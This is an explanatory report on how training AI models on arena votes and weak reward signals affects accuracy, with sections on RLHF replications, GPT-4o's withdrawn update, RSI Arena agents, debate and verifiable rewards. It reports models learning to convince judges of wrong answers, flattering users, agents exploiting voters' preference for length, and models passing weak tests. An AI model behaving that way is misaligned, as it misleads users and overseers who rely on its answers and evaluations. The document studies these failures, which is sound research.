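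The language model usually could not determine the correct answer, and the reward model could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so the language model could increase its reward only by producing better arguments. One trained model chose the same option in about 98% of its answers, regardless of the question.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage. They also switched to a newer language model that could handle longer texts and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

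This seriously weakens the original result as evidence about ordinary RLHF, in which developers would try to give a model the information it needs. Wen's team told the critics that they limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators often have no time to check a long source. That is a fair description of many arena voters, but it does not explain why the language model also lacked the passage. The original paper does not mention either limitation.

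Chandna and colleagues replicated only one of the three setups and did not repeat the part with human judges. That part matters because a model can become more accurate while its remaining errors become more convincing. Suppose that people approved 47% of the wrong answers before the corrected training and 70% afterwards, as in the original study. The share of all answers that were both wrong and approved would still fall, from 24% (0.51 × 0.47) to 20% (0.28 × 0.70), so users would be better off overall, though worse at spotting the remaining errors.

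The programming result still holds, but the evidence for it is weaker. The experiment's code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that judges found hard to read. The result also provides little evidence about votes, since the reward came from two easy tests.

### More arena data, similar test scores

Training on arena data can greatly improve a model's performance on arena questions without making it more knowledgeable. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of a small language model, varying only how much of the training data came from arena battles. They compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult arena prompts, using GPT-4o as the judge, and tested each copy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in academic subjects.

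| Share of training data from the arena | Win rate on arena prompts | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

On Arena's scale, the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% equals about 205 points. MMLU scores fell slightly, but the copy with the most arena data did better than the one with less, so the scores show no clear downward trend. They are better evidence that arena data doesn't add general knowledge than that it destroys existing knowledge.

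The experiment also does not isolate the effect of votes. The models learned from examples by ordinary fine-tuning, without a reward model. Some of the gain probably came from practice on the kinds of questions arena visitors ask, which often recur. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word the next month. The win rates come from an AI judge, which may reward style more or less than people do.

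Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models competed on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared in fewer battles than its rivals. This gave them a reason to look for faults in the arena, but the experiment is simple enough for another developer to repeat.

### Ten models trained after reading their votes

The most recent evidence comes from *RSI Arena* (October 2026), in which ten AI agents each trained a chat model from the same NVIDIA base model, and visitors voted on the results. Each agent then received the 213 to 276 battles its model had taken part in, with the votes, and had three more days to improve the model before a second round of voting. NVIDIA's own chat version of the base model competed in both rounds as a fixed point of comparison.

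Eight of the ten models gained on NVIDIA's version, with a median gain of 28 points after style control. The table gives the ten models' average scores on some of the tests with right and wrong answers.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 62.6 | 61.9 |
| AA-Omniscience (facts, with a penalty for wrong answers) | −61.3 | −61.9 |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 13.2 | 12.7 |
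| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 24.6 | 26.4 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 17.3 | 16.9 |

Accuracy hardly changed on average, and changes in the ten models' human ratings had almost no relation to changes in their benchmark results (a correlation of −0.19). Honesty did not generally decline either, and six of the ten models improved on a test of whether they lie under pressure.

The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained the most with voters. Its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, and it gained 172 points on NVIDIA's version. This was partly a real improvement, since many of its earlier answers had been too short to be useful. Its scores also rose from 57.9 to 62.7 on MMLU-Pro and from 14.9 to 26.9 on LiveCodeBench, but they fell slightly on graduate-level science and scientific programming, so voters saw a much larger improvement than the tests showed.

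Some of the agents worked out what voters liked. One concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes and changed its model's instructions and training answers to encourage longer responses. Another used a reward model to help choose its prompts and checkpoints (saved versions of its model), although the agent had measured that the reward model predicted votes about as well as length alone.

The votes may not have caused all of these changes. The agents also had three more days of computing time, and no control group trained for three days without the votes. One agent, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, did not train on its battles, and its model still gained 68 points. Each agent also had feedback from only a few hundred battles, far less than a large developer could collect.

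### Choosing a reward model by its agreement with voters

The choice of reward model can also build voters' preferences into training. Frick and colleagues tested which measures of a reward model best predict the result of training. They trained nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the same 8,000 prompts, each with a different reward model. They then put the copies into Chatbot Arena for six days and collected 12,190 votes.

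The best copy scored 1216, compared with 1178 for the untrained model and 1228 for Llama 3.1 70B, a model almost nine times as large. Four copies scored slightly lower than the untrained model, but the differences were within the margin of error.

The best predictor of a copy's score was how often its reward model agreed with human votes in a separate set of battles, with a correlation of 0.77. Tests of whether the reward model preferred correct answers also predicted the score, but less well. For the nine reward models, the published average scores on those tests correlate at about 0.6 with the final arena scores. Without the top reward model, which did best on both, the correlation is about 0.3.

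A developer who wants a higher arena score should therefore choose the reward model that agrees with voters. This is unsurprising, because votes were also the measure of success. Frick and colleagues did not use the trained models' accuracy as the outcome, so the study can't show which kind of test a developer should use to get correct answers. When they applied style control to the final scores, agreement with votes predicted them slightly less well, while the correctness tests predicted them about as well as before. With only nine reward models, the true value behind a correlation of 0.77 could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95.

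Overall agreement also counts all of a reward model's mistakes equally, but *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that different mistakes affect training in different ways. For example, overrating a kind of wrong answer does little harm if the language model never writes it, but serious harm if the model writes it often enough for training to reinforce it.

Arena now also uses reward models built from its votes to rank models. This system, AutoEval, launched on 30 July 2026, according to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026). Arena (2026) says AutoEval gives a new model an immediate score while human votes accumulate. The company also uses more than 5 million votes in Max, which chooses the AI model to answer a user's question.

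AutoEval saves time, but it can't be expected to correct a mistake that voters make consistently. If voters tend to miss a certain kind of error, a reward model that predicts their votes well won't penalize it either. Human votes will then appear to confirm the automatic score, because neither reflects the error. A developer that tuned a model against such scores before release could also exploit the reward model's own mistakes, as in the best-of-32 test, although later human votes might expose some of this.

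### Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised the arena score of an experimental chat version of its Maverick model, which was not the version developers could download. LMArena then said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was customized for human preference. It also released more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head battles and said style and tone had been important to the model's results. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private Meta models in the arena before the launch. Testing many variants and promoting the one with the best score also optimizes for votes, even without training on them.

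In the same month, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, a few days after releasing it. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI said in May that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Its pre-release tests and a trial with a small number of users had generally looked good.

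The Maverick battles record which answers people preferred, and OpenAI described a change in how the model treated its users, so neither case by itself measures lost factual accuracy. A thumbs-up also differs from an arena vote because the user rates a single answer without seeing an alternative. But both come from the person who asked the question, and Shapira and colleagues expect the bias towards agreement to be worst in that situation. Chandna and colleagues also distinguish user feedback from paid annotators' feedback, and attribute the problems in deployed systems to user feedback.

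### Votes as one part of a mixture

Laboratories that train models on votes also pay experts to judge answers and use verifiable rewards, such as unit tests for code. Both can penalize errors that voters miss.

The other rewards help more when they cover the same questions as the votes. In the earlier example, strong training on votes (β = 5) raised a language model's error rate on one kind of question from 20% to 65%. If an automatic check also gave each correct answer one extra point, the same training would reduce the error rate to about 1%. On similar questions without a check, the error rate would still rise to 65% unless the model carried over what it had learned from the checked ones. Mathematics and programming are easier to check automatically than history or law, so votes could do the most harm on factual questions that no automatic check covers.

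Outsiders know some of what goes into these mixtures, but usually not the proportions. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI listed correctness, helpfulness, safety, compliance with its written guidelines and whether users like the answers among the things it rewards, but did not say how much each one counts. NVIDIA has been more open about its use of Arena votes. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the arena's data by early 2025. They think developers are probably using such data, but they have no direct evidence of how.

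The agents in *RSI Arena* published more detailed recipes. MiMo-V2.6-Pro combined preference labels from its battles, corrected solutions to mathematics problems, and examples that discouraged repetition. GPT-6 Astra went through 170 of its battles and wrote 76 corrected answers of its own rather than simply copying the winning ones. It then trained its model on these, adding 988 of the model's earlier answers to keep it from changing too much. The new model's answers were shorter than before, and with style control it remained level with NVIDIA's version. It followed instructions better, but its score on MMLU-Pro fell from 69.0 to 61.9.

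## What helps voters catch errors, and what can replace their votes

Developers would train on fewer mistaken votes if voters caught more errors or if something other than a vote decided which answer was correct. Researchers have tried several ways to help voters, with mixed results. Automatic checks can replace votes in parts of mathematics and programming, but much of what people ask an AI model has no such check.

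### Running the code before the vote

BigCodeArena removes most of the effort of testing a program. The site runs both programs and shows the results side by side once both have finished, so a faster model gains no advantage. Visitors can click through an app, type into it or edit the code before they vote. These features may be why its voters agreed with experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other.

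However, nobody voted on the same programs without running them, so the study has no control group and other things could explain the high agreement. The researchers recruited 15 volunteer experts to vote alongside the public and gave them detailed guidelines. They also collected more than 14,000 conversations but kept only 4,731 votes, all from conversations with at least two turns in which the code had run. These voters were probably more careful than most arena visitors.

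Fifteen AI models predicted the human votes, first from the code alone and then with logs and screenshots of the results. Thirteen did better with the results. GPT-4o's agreement with voters rose from 54.6% to 63.8%, with three verdicts to choose from. The seven proprietary models gained about 15 points on average when the task was to draw a diagram, but only about 5 when it was to build a web page. So the results clearly influenced how people voted, but it is less certain that they made the votes more accurate, because a page can look good and still contain bugs.

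Visitors also tested briefly, using the program for 30 seconds or less in 72% of the recorded sessions and for more than two minutes in only 5.5%. In half a minute, a visitor can discover that a button does nothing, but will rarely find a bug that affects one input in 100.

### Critics and debates

An AI critic that points out possible errors could help a voter who does not know what to test, even if the critic is sometimes wrong. Suppose a critic flags 70% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. Given one of each, it would flag only the wrong answer 56% of the time and only the right answer 6% of the time. A voter who rejects an answer when it is the only one flagged, and otherwise tosses a coin, would choose the wrong answer 25% of the time, compared with 50% by coin toss alone.

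The voter could do better by checking the criticism, which may be easier than checking the whole answer. When the criticism is also hard to judge, hearing a reply helps. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this idea, known as debate, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*.

The questions were about science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens, which the human judges could not read. Each judge saw a question with one right and one wrong answer. Two copies of an AI model, both with access to the story, argued for opposite answers over three rounds, with at most 150 words per turn. Software marked each quotation that matched the story, so the judges knew which ones were genuine. In a comparison called consultancy, judges heard from only one model, which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

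Judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no help.

Khan and colleagues also tested how making the models more persuasive affected AI judges. The judges became less accurate when consultants were more persuasive but more accurate when debaters were, because the extra skill helped the debater arguing for the right answer more than it helped the opponent. RLHF also makes answers more persuasive, so it might do less harm if voters could hear an equally skilled opponent reply.

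Two later experiments measured people's accuracy before and after they heard the arguments. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also compared debate with a single adviser.

| Experiment | Debate | One adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues (without help → with help) | 60% → 88% | 60% → 78% |
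| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (before → after) | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* (before → after) | 41% → 58% | 51% → 49% |

Debate beat a single adviser each time, but the gains varied a lot. In the last experiment, the debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. That paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related subtopics, but the gain there (from 51% to 58%) was not statistically significant.

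A single adviser can also do harm. In the COVID-19 experiment, accuracy among people who began with mainstream beliefs fell from 65.5% to 52.6% when the adviser argued against those beliefs. An arena visitor at least sees a second answer, although it may not mention the disputed point.

Adding debate to an arena would not be simple. Khan and colleagues always gave the judges one right answer and one wrong one, but in many arena battles both answers are right. Models that had to attack each other's correct answers might invent faults. The judges also relied on verified quotations from the story. Without them, a debater could make up a version that supported its answer. Debates about historical claims could also use verified quotations from sources, but no text can settle which career someone should choose.

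Debate is also slow. The judges spent over 1,000 hours on 6,476 judgments, or at least nine minutes each. At that rate, 100,000 votes would take more than 15,000 hours. The judges had also been trained, after which the researchers kept 21 of the original 30.

Developers might instead use debate to produce a smaller number of training labels. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies this use with a judge weaker than the model it evaluates. The paper cites an earlier comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best, though every method succeeded less often as the supervised model became stronger.

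### When the helper is wrong

An AI fact-checker that gives the voter a verdict can introduce mistakes of its own. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters judged whether sentences were factually correct, with different kinds of help from an AI model. When the model was wrong, they did worse with its verdict, evidence and reasoning than without help.

Raters who saw only search results, or two contrasting verdicts presented as a debate, did about as well as they had without help, whether the model was right or wrong. The researchers suspect the raters may have ignored this material. Debate may have worked better for Khan and colleagues because their judges had no other way to learn about the story.

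*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared tools for checking AI answers against a source document. People accepted more answers and trusted the AI more when they had an AI-written explanation along with the document than when they had only the document. They did not rate the explanation as more trustworthy than the document. Another aid, TopK, made people accept fewer answers. Accepting more answers is good only if the extra ones are correct, so an arena should judge these tools by the errors they help voters catch rather than by how much voters like the tools.

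The experiment by Si and colleagues gives enough detail to estimate how accurate a helper has to be. Compared with no help, ChatGPT's explanations raised people's accuracy by 26 points when it was right about a claim and lowered it by 14 points when it was wrong. If a is the share of claims the helper gets right, its explanations improve accuracy when

$$0.26\,a > 0.14\,(1-a)$$

which means when a is above 35%. The Wikipedia passages in that experiment are harder to beat. By the same calculation, the explanations beat the passages only if the helper is right more than about 70% of the time. These thresholds are rough, because the groups were small and people might trust a better helper more.

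Current models probably pass both thresholds on routine facts. But a helper also makes voters' mistakes more alike, so collecting more votes will not correct them. If Arena showed voters the verdicts behind its factuality labels, the votes and labels would also share mistakes. They would agree more often, but neither would become a better test of the other.

### Bonuses and required corrections

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested whether money makes people check more carefully. They asked 2,784 people to review ten values that an AI system had supposedly extracted from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves, so they knew which were wrong. They scored people on the last seven tables, four of which had an incorrect suggestion.

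Half of the participants could win a £0.75 bonus, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they finished in the most accurate 10%. The bonus made no meaningful difference, but it was worth only about 7.5 pence to an average participant, so we can't conclude much about larger rewards. In the study by Wen and colleagues, people earned more for correct judgments but still approved most of the trained model's wrong answers in the reading task.

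Paying voters also cannot give them knowledge they lack. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of values copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the rules for counting emissions. An arena that paid for accuracy could also reward correct votes only on questions whose answers its operators already knew.

Beck and colleagues also required half of the participants to type in the right value whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong. These participants flagged fewer suggestions. They missed more real errors but raised fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy did not fall (68%, compared with 66% for the others). Accuracy also did not differ between the groups in a regression that accounted for other factors.

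An arena that asked voters to explain every error they reported would probably also receive fewer reports. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group flag errors and another correct them, so that flagging takes no extra effort.

The experiment also tested whether early mistakes made people more alert to later ones. The first three suggestions were all wrong for some participants and all correct for the others. This made no clear difference to how many errors they caught later.

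Attitudes toward AI mattered more. People sceptical of AI were more accurate and missed fewer errors than people who liked it, although the sceptics also rejected more correct suggestions. People who visit an arena for fun probably like AI more than average, so they may be worse than average at this kind of checking.

### Asking about accuracy separately

A vote combines several judgments. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends asking raters about specific qualities, such as whether an answer is accurate, complete and clearly written. BigCodeArena already offers optional questions like these, including one about correctness.

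Separate ratings for accuracy and helpfulness would identify people who notice an error and vote for the answer anyway. A developer could then treat their votes as evidence about helpfulness but not about accuracy. But asking voters about accuracy does not give them the knowledge to judge it, and Wu and Aji's crowd still missed major errors when asked about accuracy separately.

Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend a "cannot judge" option and say that raters should not be penalized for using it. In surveys, adding "I don't know" can change the results a lot, because some people otherwise give an opinion they do not have. Ghafouri and colleagues do not test either change on votes about AI answers. Reviewers of SciArena votes could not judge 17 of the 150 they looked at, which suggests how often such an option might be useful.

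The benefit of a "cannot judge" option depends on whether voters know when they are guessing. In the earlier example, voters notice the error in 400 of 1,000 battles, and wrong answers win 380. The table shows what happens if some voters choose "cannot judge" instead of picking an answer.

| Who chooses "cannot judge" | Votes left | Wrong answers win |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,000 | 38% |
| Half of those who noticed no error | 700 | 29% |
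| All of those who noticed no error | 400 | 5% |
| Half of all voters, at random | 500 | 38% |

The judges in the debate experiment could partly tell when they were guessing. When Khan and colleagues discarded verdicts with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and the judges were right on 94% of those. The discarded verdicts must have been right only about 77% of the time. Kaufman's programmers were about equally confident about correct and incorrect code, so a "cannot judge" button would have removed few of their mistakes.

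Another way to find guesses is to ask people the same question twice. Ghafouri and colleagues found that one rater scored the same accurate answer about geocaching 89 out of 100 on one occasion and 15 on another. They suggest repeating 5% to 8% of items, which would add about $250 to a $5,000 project. Each rater needs at least 15 to 20 repeated items, so at 5% repetition, each would have to rate 300 to 400 items in total. That is practical for paid raters but not for most arena visitors. Repeating questions also cannot detect a voter who misses the same error both times. Whether removing inconsistent raters produces better reward models is still unknown.

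### Asking again after a month

People often learn whether an answer was good only after they have used it. Surge AI builds on this idea in Antidote, a leaderboard it promotes as a replacement for LMArena's. Antidote is meant to identify the answer the user would still be glad to have a month later.

Antidote has experts grade answers to questions from their own past instead of waiting a month to see how things turn out. The experts often already know the outcome. A programmer might submit a bug that took days to fix and see which model finds the cause. The company says raters check every citation, run every piece of code and sometimes spend hours on a single answer.

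In one of its examples, experts opened the citations in an answer about dopamine receptors and found that the papers were real but unrelated to the claims. In another, a rater who lived near Latham, New York, found that most of the restaurants in an answer about nearby towns did not exist. The raters in both cases had knowledge or time that a casual voter may lack.

Surge AI has the same commercial interest here as in its audit of arena votes, and it gives no figures for how often its raters agree with each other or catch planted errors. Its examples are plausible but do not show how much better Antidote's rankings are. Questions whose outcome a rater knows may also be unusual, since people are more likely to remember a problem they solved than one they gave up on.

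An arena could run a real version by emailing visitors a month after they vote. This would work best for experience goods, such as a program the visitor has since used, and would do little to expose a false historical claim. Many visitors would not reply, and those whose answer had failed badly might be the most likely to reply. A month is also a long wait for a ranking when developers release new models so often.

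### Rewards from automatic checks

If a computer can check an answer, training does not need voters to judge whether it is correct. For a mathematics problem with a known solution, the developer tells the model to put its final answer in a fixed place, and a program compares it with the solution. For code, a program runs unit tests, each of which gives the code an input and checks the output. The answer earns a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.

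In one common method, the model writes several answers to the same problem, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If right answers score 1, wrong ones score 0, and two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25. The right answers are then 0.75 above the average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time.

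The models that Wen and colleagues rewarded for correct answers misled people less, perhaps because a confident tone does not increase the reward when the reward depends on correctness.

The check has to be good, though. Suppose a model writes a correct program 30% of the time, and 10% of its wrong programs pass the tests. Then 7 wrong programs earn the reward for every 30 correct ones. Training on the tests alone makes both kinds more likely by the same factor, so the model's accuracy would level off at 30/37, or about 81%. If half the wrong programs passed, it would level off at 46%. In practice, a model may also find new ways to pass weak tests, which would lower these figures.

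A check on the final result also misses errors in the rest of the answer. A solution can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, and a correct program can come with a misleading explanation. Proof checkers such as Lean verify every step, but only in proofs written in their own formal language.

Open-ended factual questions are harder to check with a program. A program can check the year of a battle, but not a page on why it happened, which may contain dozens of claims and leave out the most important one. Developers can use an AI fact-checker instead, as Arena does for its factuality labels, but the checker's mistakes then affect the reward. Questions that ask for advice may have no correct answer, because the best career or savings plan depends on the person.

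Ghafouri and colleagues accept that verifiable rewards may make human preferences less important, but point out that developers still depend on human judgments for safety training, personalization and evaluation.

### Dividing a training set between votes and checks

Developers can therefore use checks for some answers and votes for the rest. In an invented example, a developer has 10,000 pairs of answers with a vote on each. Of these, 3,000 are about mathematics or code, which automatic tests can check. Another 4,000 make factual claims that an AI checker can compare with sources. The remaining 3,000 are advice, poems and other answers with nothing to check.

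| Result of the check | Mathematics and code | Facts | Advice and writing | What decides the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer passes and the other fails | 900 | 1,000 | – | The check |
| Both pass | 1,500 | 1,800 | – | The vote |
| Both fail | 600 | 600 | – | Neither |
| The checker is unsure | – | 600 | – | An expert |
| Nothing to check | – | – | 3,000 | The vote |

Automatic tests and a fact-checker determine 1,900 labels. If wrong answers win 30% of votes against right ones, votes alone would mislabel 570 of these pairs. If the tests are wrong 2% of the time and the fact-checker 10%, they mislabel 118. Experts would need 40 hours to spend four minutes on each of the 600 uncertain pairs.

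Votes still decide the labels for 6,300 pairs. In 3,300 of them, both answers pass the checks, so voters can safely favor the clearer or friendlier one, to the extent that the checks are reliable. The other 3,000 pairs have nothing to check, so bad advice in a reassuring tone can still win.

The developer then has to combine the two kinds of label. The simplest way is to train a reward model on the 6,300 votes and add a bonus for correctness:

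$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{votes}} + \lambda c$$

Here c is 1 if an answer passes its check and 0 if it fails, and λ sets the size of the bonus. The bonus must be larger than any advantage an answer can get from its style. In the earlier example, the reward model scored confident answers 1.05 points higher than hedged ones. A confident wrong answer would therefore still beat a hedged right one by 0.05 points if λ were 1, but would lose by 1.95 if λ were 3. For questions that have a check, the developer could instead ignore the vote-based score unless the answer passes, which removes the need to choose λ.

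If voters prefer the more confident of two correct answers, the model learns to sound confident, and may do so even when it is wrong. To help correct this, the developer could ignore the votes on the 1,200 pairs in which both answers are wrong and prefer whichever answer expresses more doubt. Leng and colleagues improved calibration in a similar way, by training a reward model to penalize high confidence in worse answers.
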